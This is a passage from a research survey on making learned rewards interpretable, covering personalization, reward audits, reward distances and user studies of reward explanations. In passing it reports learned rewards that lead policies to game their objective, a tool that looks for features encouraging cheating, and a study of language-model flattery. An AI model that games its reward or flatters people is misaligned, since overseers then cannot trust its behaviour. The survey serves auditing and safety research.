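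*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses the same kind of reward and focuses on choosing informative questions. After each answer from the user, the method finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and generates two responses that differ mainly in that direction. In a simulation, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

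They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to set the weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's usual answer and a personalised version. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that a few minutes of comparisons can improve the answers a person gets, but the experiment did not test whether the weights describe the person correctly.

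### Dimensions without names

Neither method names the features it learns, so a user can understand very little from the contribution of "feature 17", although Barreto and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum should make each feature's contribution easier to interpret.

The features are also ambiguous, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. Suppose one feature measures how formal an answer is and another how brief it is, and a user's weights on them are 2 and 1. A network could make the same predictions with the features "formal plus brief" and "formal minus brief", weighted 1.5 and 0.5, but only the original weights show directly that the user cares twice as much about formality as about brevity. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which controls their overall size but still allows the features to be rotated into one another.

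Shenfeld and colleagues name the dimensions after learning them. They show GPT-4 the answers that score highest and lowest on each dimension and ask it for a label. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These resemble the traits the researchers had given the simulated users, so they are at least plausible. The labels can't be checked this way with real users, because there is no list of their traits.

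*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies the same approach to a much longer list. It breaks a reward model's internal activity into too many features for anyone to read by hand, and GPT-4o names each one from the passages that activate it. Feature 60427, for example, supposedly concerns ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Each name is a hypothesis about what the feature measures, which one can test by writing new passages that should or shouldn't activate the feature.

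### Descriptions in words

A language model can also describe a user's preferences in plain sentences, which the user can read and correct without mathematics. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) introduces PROSE, a method that infers such descriptions from demonstrations. PROSE writes a text from the current description, compares it with what the user wrote for the same task, and revises the description to reduce the difference. After repeating these steps, it splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and removes those that the user's other writing does not support.

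GPT-4o simulated the users, each with a hidden list of preferences and five writing samples. A language model scored new texts from −2 to 2 on how well they followed the hidden preferences. The reported scores are averages over four models.

| What the writing model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's earlier texts | 1.37 |
| Both | 1.49 |
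| The true preferences | 1.83 |

Five samples were enough for a useful description, but the samples themselves worked better on average. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the description scored slightly higher (1.35 against 1.32), so the samples may be less necessary with today's much stronger models. Sixteen people compared the results, and 69% of the time they preferred texts based on both the description and the samples to texts based on the samples alone.

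The descriptions were less accurate than the writing they produced. On a separate scale for similarity to the hidden preferences, the descriptions scored 1.49, while the true preferences scored 3.87. For example, if a user's hidden preference was to write in the style of a tweet, a model might list emojis and one or two specific hashtags. Those rules can produce a passable tweet, but they misstate what the user wants and could work badly in another kind of text.

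Real users are harder to describe. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds a short persona for each of several hundred chatbot users, usually from 5 to 15 of their comparisons. A language model guesses why the user preferred one answer, and the method summarises the explanations that help to predict the user's other choices. On data from the website Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 56.7% of choices correctly with no information about the user, 53.7% with only a persona, and 62.0% with a few of the user's past choices, with or without the persona. These figures have margins of error of about 4 points. A smaller model did benefit from personas when it used better instructions for writing them, and its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 59.2%.

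Ryan and colleagues also checked whether the personas were accurate. Some users had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched its user's statement. The best personas matched 56.1% of the time, but they also matched a randomly chosen other user's statement 46% to 47% of the time. So most of the apparent accuracy comes from wishes that many people share, such as clear and accurate answers. Someone who agrees with their own persona may be agreeing with a description that would also fit many other users.

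A convincing explanation is also weak evidence because a language model may be able to explain either choice. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) has a language model write a persona of someone who would prefer a given answer, both for answers people chose and for answers they rejected. An explanation should therefore be trusted only if it also predicts further choices. PROSE and Ryan and colleagues' method both include a check of this kind.

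A fixed description may also not fit a particular request. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) separates a user's fixed profile from the preference that applies to a given request. A person who likes brief emails may still want a long explanation of a contract. A weighted sum can express this with a term that multiplies brevity by the type of request, while a written description needs an explicit exception.

Even an accurate description can affect a model in ways a human reader would not expect. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues sorted the items in PROSE's descriptions by length, performance fell by 11% on average, although the new order would not change the meaning for a person.

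## Audits of learned rewards

Auditors look for faults such as PARED's length shortcut before anyone relies on a system, and named features give them something specific to ask about.

Penalties of 0.43 per minute and 0.75 per turn fit both of the driver's choices, which means the driver would accept 1.75 extra minutes to avoid a turn. An auditor can also use these penalties to predict the effect of a change without the retraining that HalfCheetah's formula needed. If the penalty for a turn doubled, the driver would take route B on 97% of trips instead of 80%, and would choose the 15-minute route over the 10-minute one on 35% of trips instead of 20%.

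A policy contains only the 80% and 20% probabilities. To find the reason for them, an auditor would have to vary the routes and infer a reward from the results. Good behaviour can also hide a wrong reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that has correctly learned which of three outcomes the user likes most but has swapped the other two. It behaves perfectly until the favourite becomes unavailable, and then it picks the worst.

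In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) expect rewards to become easier to understand than policies as systems improve. They borrow Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city who cannot predict the driver's turns but knows the car will reach the airport. More capable systems will find more complicated ways of reaching their goals, while people's goals should stay about as complicated as they are now. But Michaud and colleagues expect those goals to be too complicated to write down by hand, so a reward could be much simpler than a policy and still be hard to read.

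### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks on transitions from an expert policy to predict the true reward in simple games. This is easier than IRL because the network receives the true reward at every step. They then inspected the networks using saliency maps, which show the parts of the input that most affect the output, and counterfactual inputs, which are artificial situations that test a guess about how the network works.

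In one game, an agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. The network received images from before and after each move. To calculate the reward properly, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second, but the saliency map showed that it used almost only the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it was checking whether any goal block was still visible, since in training the block disappeared only when the agent stood on it. They confirmed this with handmade images. The network gave a reward of about 1 when the goal was removed, and about 0 when there were two goals and one was covered.

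This fault did no harm when the researchers trained a policy in a grid with two goals. The reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. But if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, a policy trained on this reward would go to that object.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the saliency map highlighted the score display. The score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward from those pixels alone. Hiding the score made the network's output very noisy, yet a policy trained on that output improved from 41% to 58% of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward. In Breakout, where the network tracked the ball, hiding the score left the output unchanged, and the corresponding figure fell slightly, from 39% to 35%. The saliency maps therefore showed what the networks relied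 on but did not predict which policies would perform poorly.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reached a similar view of saliency maps for Atari policies in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found that the explanations people draw from these maps are often subjective and unfalsifiable, and recommended using the maps to explore rather than to explain. The grid example follows this advice, because the map only suggested a hypothesis, which the handmade images then tested. Michaud and colleagues warn that their tools can create a false sense of security, since an auditor finds only the faults that someone thinks to test for.

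### Simpler versions of the same reward

A learned reward may be hard to read partly because of shaping, which changes the reward of individual steps without changing the best policy. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) remove shaping before anyone looks at the reward, by searching for the shaping function Φ that makes the reward simplest. One measure of simplicity favours rewards close to zero on most steps, and another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. The method only requires computing the original reward, so it works with any kind of network.

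Jenner and Gleave added confusing shaping to simple rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, and the method recovered something close to the originals. It did less well on rewards learned with AIRL or from preference comparisons, which still looked noisy afterwards. If shaping cannot account for the noise, the learned reward probably contains real errors.

However, the simplest version can be less meaningful than a more complex one. Suppose each half of route B takes 6 minutes, the only turn is in the second half, and each minute or turn lowers the reward by 0.5. The halves then have rewards of −3 and −3.5. The smoothest equivalent reward is −3.25 for each half, which hides the turn. Jenner and Gleave suggest showing people several simplified versions, which would help here, but a list of features would show the turn directly.

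### What a surrogate can miss

An auditor can also fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to an opaque one and read the surrogate instead. As Jenner and Gleave point out, a surrogate for a reward is usually not equivalent to the original, so it can omit a fault that the original has.

*Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a surrogate for a policy. The data came from a Singapore travel survey in which 21,936 people reported one day's activities. The researchers divided the day into 96 steps of 15 minutes and used AIRL to learn a neural reward and policy for choosing among home, work, school, other activities and travel. For people not used in training, the policy's simulated days matched 80.4% of the recorded steps, compared with 77.3% for behaviour cloning.

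The surrogate was a multinomial logit model, which scores each activity with a weighted sum of features and turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential rule. Liang and colleagues fitted it to the neural policy's probabilities, and it matched 77.5% of steps, up from 75.0% when they fitted it to the survey alone. Its weights are readable, and show, for example, that people become more likely to go home the longer they have been out. But the weights only describe what people do, so they show that homemakers spend more time at home without showing whether they like being there.

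The surrogate logit model also misses patterns that its form cannot express. Under the neural reward, staying at an activity generally becomes more rewarding at first and then less. The logit model cannot represent such a preferred length of stay because it has only one weight per activity for duration.

Liang and colleagues interpreted the reward network separately, by adding up each person's rewards over the day. School days ranked highest, followed by regular commuting, and the lowest group was mostly homemakers. Women made up 20% of the top group and more than 70% of the bottom one. The researchers suggest that household duties may not produce socially recognised value, but acknowledge that how well these rewards match people's own perceptions is largely unexplored.

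AIRL's formula suggests a simpler explanation. If training succeeds perfectly, the discriminator always outputs 0.5, so the learned score equals the logarithm of the action's probability. A pupil who stays at school with probability 0.98 then gets −0.02 for that step, while someone who leaves home when the probability of leaving is 0.05 gets −3. Predictable days therefore score highest, whether or not people enjoy them. If Liang and colleagues' training came close to this ideal, the ranking mainly measures routine. That would also explain why setting out received the lowest rewards, which they attributed to a dislike of travel, and why later steps of the same journey scored higher.

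### Measuring the distance between rewards

Auditors may want to know how far a learned reward is from a correct one, or whether two methods found the same reward. Comparing the weights directly can mislead. Suppose one driver has a weight of −0.5 on both minutes and turns, a second has −1 on both, and a third has −0.5 on minutes and 0 on turns. The first driver's weights are closer to the third's than to the second's (a distance of 0.5 against 0.71). But the first two drivers rank every route in the same order, while the third ignores turns and prefers route A. Measuring time in seconds instead of minutes would also divide the weight on time by 60 without changing anyone's choices.

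Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC to avoid these problems. It first removes shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. A bonus for reaching the bridge raises the reward for entering it and lowers the reward for every way of leaving it, and the averages in the formula cancel both effects. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, so their scale doesn't affect the result. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. If minutes and turns vary independently and have equal variance after standardisation, the first and third drivers' rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38, while the first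 two drivers' rewards have a distance of 0.

EPIC can detect differences between rewards that behaviour in one environment does not show. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that lead to the same best path on a small grid when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 because one includes a large penalty for falling off a cliff, which changes the best path once the agent can slip.

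They also tested learned rewards in a maze, then moved a wall and trained new policies on the same rewards. "Mirage" is a deliberately faulty reward that is higher near a false goal than at the real one. Higher returns are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves | Return in the changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −6.6 |
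| Learned from the true reward's values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards with a small distance produced good policies. The AIRL results also give reason for caution about the maze experiment by Fu and colleagues. The state-only reward transferred almost perfectly there, but it failed when Gleave and colleagues used the same type of maze. Mirage shows that EPIC depends on the sample of transitions. Random moves rarely reached the false goal, so the distance was tiny, while the mixed sample revealed the problem.

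Gleave and colleagues proved that a small enough distance limits how much a policy can lose, if the sample covers the situations that the best policies reach. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9 and otherwise favourable values, keeping the loss within 1 would require a distance below about 0.006, yet the reward learned from preferences did well at ten times that distance. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of this kind can guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. An auditor without the true reward can't measure the distance to it and can only check whether several learned rewards agree.

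### Accurate rewards that led to bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a learned reward's good test score does little to guarantee that a policy trained on it will succeed. They trained neural rewards on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot trajectories, labelled according to the true reward. The training data were preferences rather than demonstrations, but the learned reward has the same role. The table shows how often each reward ranked new pairs correctly and how often a policy trained on it completed the task.

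| Task | Correct on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failed policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not in the policy training. The failed policies had moved into situations the comparisons did not cover. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head because its reward depended on the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, not the distance between them. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two measures agree.

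An auditor with a list of named features would probably have caught the spinning. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data, and a person would question why a robot should be rewarded for moving its joints quickly. But the effect of speed was small, and it mattered only because the policy pushed speed far beyond its usual range. An auditor therefore has to consider how far a policy can push a feature as well as the feature's weight. Removing features that had no role in the true reward, including joint speed, greatly improved the policy.

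The feeding fault is harder to notice. A negative weight on a feature labelled "spoon to mouth" would look sensible unless the label also included the fact that the value becomes negative behind the mouth. Someone writing the features by hand would more likely have used the distance itself, which rules out this mistake. In the scratching task, more data and a larger network did not help, but adding one feature, "scratched", greatly improved performance.

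Readable features help least when the reward lacks a feature it needs. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward network's inputs, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. Nothing in such a reward looks wrong, so a reader has to notice that food is missing from the list of features. The researchers diagnosed several of these faults with saliency maps over named inputs, such as joint speeds, so naming the inputs helped even though the reward was a network. But they had already watched the robots fail, and an auditor who had only the reward might have missed some of the faults.

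### Audits of language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model learned from human preferences, which outsiders can rarely see. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct such a reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language under a known reward. They then fitted a new reward that had to score non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The fitted reward classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

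Retraining the original small model with the reconstructed reward lowered the estimated probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as far as the true reward did (6.7%). Neither reward made much difference for the larger model.

This is limited evidence that IRL can reveal an unknown goal. The main experiment used sentences already labelled as toxic or non-toxic as a stand-in for perfect demonstrations. The accuracy therefore mainly shows that a simple classifier can recognise toxicity. The auditors also knew which goal to look for. Joselowitz and colleagues describe a weighted sum of features with clear human meanings, but the features they used were the model's internal numbers, which have no names.

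The fitting produced 60 versions of the reward, one after each round of training. Eight of the good ones classified text about equally well, but some gave large penalties for toxic sentences and others gave large rewards for harmless ones. Every version came from the same data, so these differences show what the data left undetermined. Joselowitz and colleagues instead consider the variety a strength, because it might reflect the variety of human preferences. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats such differences as uncertainty, using Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards and to flag prompts for which the inferred goal is unreliable. A follow-up, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), concentrated the fitting on pairs that the reward misclassified or scored almost equally, which improved the reconstruction.

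Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, started with named values instead. They used a model from psychology of how people choose polite words. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted, and the speaker picks one of eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The value of a phrase is

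ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · self-presentation

Informativeness measures how well the listener can work out the true rating, and kindness measures how good a rating the listener will infer. Self-presentation measures how clearly the speaker comes across as having a given mix of honesty and kindness, described by a number φ that runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. The speaker is exponentially more likely to choose better phrases, as in the driver's model.

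Letting models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reason briefly before answering raised φ by 0.23, meaning the models presented themselves as more honest. Telling a model to be informative or kind shifted its weights in the expected direction, but much further than the same instruction shifted people's. In smaller open models, most of the change happened in the first quarter of preference training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data.

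The researchers had also predicted that flattery would appear as a kind self-image and a high weight on self-presentation, with low weights on informativeness and actual kindness. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good. That instruction is close to a request for flattery, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery about the models.

These weights are as easy to read as the driver's, but the list of values came from research on people, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other values might describe language models better. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, so the model captures some of the pattern in the answers but leaves much unexplained.

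Newer methods try to find the list of values automatically. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) adds objectives one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not, and a language model checks that each is understandable and changes predictably during training. When the true objectives were known, the method accounted for over 90% of the effect of training. In a test on safety training, it uncovered an unwanted incentive to discuss illegal acts more freely, which other methods rarely found. *IR³* reconstructs a reward from a trained model's behaviour and looks for features that encourage cheating, so that developers can correct them.

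An automatically chosen name may not describe what the feature measures. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a simple test for features that supposedly measure quality. The auditor scrambles the texts and scores them again. If the scores still separate good texts from bad ones, the feature depends on word choice.

### Inferred rewards and internal mechanisms

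A system may not contain the reward inferred from its choices, even if that reward describes the choices accurately. Suppose an auditor applies IRL to a clone of the two-route driver's policy. The clone is a table with two entries, 80% for route B and 20% for the 15-minute route. IRL would infer the same penalties as for the driver, 0.43 per minute and 0.75 per turn, although the clone contains no information about minutes or turns. These penalties describe the clone's choices correctly, but they would also give a prediction for a new route such as C, for which the clone has no entry.

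Building the reward from a system's internal activity only partly closes this gap. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each state by the average of a language model's activations in that state, then uses maximum-entropy IRL to find weights that explain the agent's actions. If the weights predict the actions well, the activations contain enough information to predict them. But the agent might still choose its actions in some other way, because the method fits the weights to those actions.

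Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Features as Rewards* that reading a concept from a network's activations shows only that the information is there. If changing that part of the activations systematically changes behaviour, the network is using it. To test an inferred penalty on turns, an auditor would have to find the activations that supposedly represent it, alter them, and check whether the system's choices shift as the reward predicts. In the clone, the auditor could alter only the two percentages.

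## Studies with people who teach or read rewards

A reward is transparent only if the people it is meant for can understand it. Researchers are poor test subjects because they know the method and, in simulation, usually the right answer. Some experiments therefore use recruited participants, who either teach a robot what matters or read a reward and answer questions about it.

### Teaching a missing feature

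Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee. Its reward includes the mug's height above the table and its tilt, but nothing about the laptop on the table. When someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot may wrongly conclude that they care about height or tilt.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Andreea Bobu and colleagues have the robot first check whether its features can explain the person's push. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder, they probably wanted something those features don't capture. The robot's confidence in its features is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two pushes. For a push of 5 units, the difference is about 1 if 4.9 units would have been enough and 24 if 1 unit would have been enough, so the robot is about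 24 times less confident in the second case. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature.

The person does this with feature traces, which are movements from a place where a concept is strong to one where it is absent. For the laptop, they hold the arm directly above it and move it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

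People find it hard to put a number on how "near the laptop" a position is, but a trace only requires them to move steadily away from the laptop. Every state on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace of n states provides n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. The traces in the experiments averaged 31 states. One trace of that length gives 465 pairs, and ten give 4,650. The pairs within a trace are not independent, because the order of the 30 neighbouring pairs implies the order of all the others. But pairs of states that are far apart still help if the person's hand wobbles, because their order is more likely to be correct.

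A small neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs, using the same formula as the driver's choice between two routes:

P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training makes the recorded orders probable and pushes all starting points towards one value and all end points towards another, which puts separate traces on a common scale. The robot then returns to the original push and updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most. A robot that starts with no features learns each one from traces, then uses maximum-entropy IRL to learn the weights from a few demonstrations.

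The resulting reward is a weighted sum of features that a person chose and can name, but each taught feature is a neural network, so its name may not match what it measures. If the person always raised the arm while moving it away from the laptop, the "laptop" feature might partly measure height. Such coincidences kept Bobu and colleagues from training well on positions and orientations together, so they gave the network only one or the other.

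### How well the taught features worked

The researchers first taught a real seven-jointed robot arm themselves. Four traces were enough for the network to learn simple features, such as the distance from the table. It needed more traces to learn a feature that penalised passing over or between two objects, and even then it learned only the feature's general shape.

They then compared the method with deep IRL, which fits a neural-network reward to demonstrations using the maximum-entropy model. In three tasks, the robot was given two features and had to learn a third. Deep IRL was given the same two features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces. The taught features led to more accurate rewards however much data the methods had. The reported statistics imply that the choice of method explains about 36% of the variation in reward error, after allowing for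 the task and the amount of data. The robot's movements improved only a little, and the same statistics imply that the choice of method explains about 2% of the variation in their quality, perhaps partly because some movements were harder than others.

In the user study, 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background, taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse, because the pandemic had ruled out using the real one. After practising on one feature, each person gave ten traces for each of three other features: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, with more room needed in front than at the sides. The features they taught had somewhat larger errors than the researchers' features, but were much closer to them in quality than to untrained networks. The difference from the researchers' features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096),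 though with only 12 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Bobu and colleagues then built rewards from the participants' features. When the robot lacked only one feature, these rewards were still clearly more accurate than those from deep IRL, and the choice of method explained about 40% of the variation in error. The advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn all its features from participants, probably because errors in several features add up. But deep IRL used expert demonstrations on the real arm, so the comparison doesn't show how participants would have done with equally good equipment. Several participants complained about the mouse, and one said they knew what the robot wanted but found it difficult to give those exact traces.

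The study tested only part of what a user would have to do. The researchers told participants which features to teach and provided the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, so no participant had to notice that something was missing or teach a complete reward.

### Telling the teacher what is wrong

A person can correct a robot more efficiently if they know what it has learned incorrectly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways of asking people for new demonstrations when a robot's reward is wrong. Participants received no guidance, saw a sample of the robot's behaviour, or were told which features the robot had got wrong. Each participant demonstrated two tasks.

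Only the explanations improved the reward on average, by 0.021 on a normalised scale (standard error 0.001). This is a small gain if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Better demonstrations may not account for all of it, because the method gave extra weight to the named features when learning from people who had received explanations. The researchers compared weighted and unweighted versions to separate the two effects.

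Average workload scores were 25.6 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 with a sample of behaviour, but the differences were not significant. Participants could not choose when to stop giving demonstrations, so the experiment does not show whether explanations reduce the number needed.

### Ways to explain a reward

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish explanations that describe features and weights from ones that show behaviour. A description can list them all, pick out the most important features, or merge several features into a broader concept, which they call an abstraction. A behavioural explanation might show the best and worst trajectories, or what the robot does in situations where a mistake would be costly.

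They also proposed four tests of understanding, in which people explain in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best behaviour.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that showing people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. However, rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more effort to read, and giving people complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than anything except showing it directly, and they reduced the workload when the reward was complex. These results support keeping feature lists short, and suggest grouping the features when a list has to be long.

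A person can know a reward's weights without knowing what behaviour they lead to. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed data from an experiment with people and found that agreement between a person's reward and a robot's has two components. One is how similar their features and weights are, and the other is how similarly they would behave. A passenger might correctly say that the driver minds a turn more than an extra minute, but still be unable to find the driver's best route on a map.

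### Simpler explanations and what they leave out

Grouping features makes an explanation simpler but loses detail. Suppose a driver's penalties are 0.7 for a right turn, 0.8 for a left turn, 1.9 for a roundabout and 2.1 for a U-turn. An explanation could group the first two as "ordinary", with a penalty of 0.75, and the other two as "awkward", with a penalty of 2. The average squared error, called the distortion, is then 0.006. Grouping right turns with roundabouts and left turns with U-turns also gives two groups, but the distortion is 0.39, almost as high as with all four in one group.

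*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) measures the complexity of a grouping by how much information it keeps about the original features. If the four manoeuvres are equally common, one group keeps 0 bits, two equal groups keep 1 bit, and four separate penalties keep 2 bits. The information bottleneck method finds groupings that predict the reward well given their complexity. The researchers also deliberately made poor groupings to vary distortion and complexity separately.

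In one experiment, 51 people saw coloured maps of the rewards in two 5 × 5 grids, with each map divided into one to eight regions. In one grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best cell, and in the other it was random. In a second experiment, with 47 people, the reward depended on the colour of the samples to be collected. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

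| Reward | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, based on distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, gradual | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, workload did rise significantly with complexity.

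The strong correlations in the grids mainly show that people could read the maps, since a map with high distortion did not contain the information they needed. The colour experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to use a reward, because participants had to look up each colour's value on one chart and apply it to a path on another. Better explanations helped them rank the colours but did not reliably help them find better paths. The researchers suggest that this may be because of the extra step of applying values from one chart to another, and because some participants found the best path by guessing.

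In both experiments, the researchers wrote the true reward and computed the groupings from it. Someone explaining a learned reward would not know the true one, so even an explanation faithful to the learned reward could describe the wrong values.

### Splitting a decision into its parts

A system can also explain an individual decision through reward decomposition, which shows how much each part of the reward contributed. With penalties of 0.43 per minute and 0.75 per turn, route A scores −4.3 for time and −3 for turns, while route B scores −5.16 and −0.75. Two pairs of bars would show that B loses a little on time but gains much more on turns.

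*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of an AI's decisions with 124 people from a university, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. Participants watched an AI-controlled tank make 14 decisions about what to attack in a simple strategy game. They predicted the target before each decision, and afterwards saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. The bars showed how many points the AI expected to gain or lose in each of six categories, such as damage to enemy forts. At the end, participants described how the AI made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

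People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, and this difference accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. Neither kind alone led to significantly better descriptions than no explanation. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who had not, the bars accounted for about 5% of the variation.

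The bars also revealed a fault. The AI predicted that it would lose points for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This was left over from training, when it had sometimes attacked friends at random. Eight of the 124 participants noticed the fault, and all eight were among the roughly half who had seen the bars. Most people who saw the bars therefore missed it.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. At one of these, the AI simply chose the enemy with the lowest health. People who saw the bars also reported mental demand 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who saw only saliency maps, a moderate effect. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people request explanations when they need them.

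The game's designers had specified the reward, so the experiment tested whether people can understand a system's trade-offs, not whether they can judge a reward learned from demonstrations. Participants also had up to eight minutes for most decisions, far more than a driver choosing a route would have.

### Rewards shaped like trees

FIRL used a tree of yes-or-no questions to construct features from demonstrations. A tree can also be the reward itself, with a number at each leaf. Methods usually learn such trees from people's comparisons between trajectories.

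Bewley and Lécué introduced this approach in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021). Each question in the tree compares one measured quantity with a threshold. The method learned compact rewards that matched the intended ones in four environments, but it sometimes relied on coincidences in the data or settled on a reward too early. A compact tree is easier to read, but its size doesn't measure what readers understand.

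Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the tree's yes-or-no questions with probabilistic ones, so that a state goes left with some probability and right otherwise. Ordinary neural-network training can then adjust the whole tree at once. The reward can be the average of all the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, or just the value of the most likely leaf. Only the second lets a reader trace a score to a few decisions.

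They tested the method on CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole and stay on its track. A program that knew the true reward compared trajectories of random movement. The pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so the comparisons contained little information about the track. The table shows the average true reward, out of 200, for policies trained on each reward.

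| Reward used in training | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, most likely leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The tree and the network had the same fault, but the tree had only three questions, and plots of them showed that the tree depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. Kalra and Brown could therefore see the problem before training a policy, whereas the network's fault showed only when its policy failed at the edge.

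This is a good example of what a readable reward can do, but Kalra and Brown interpreted the trees themselves. They had written the true reward and knew that the track mattered. Someone who didn't know that could easily have overlooked the missing rule, like the missing food in the feeding robot's reward.

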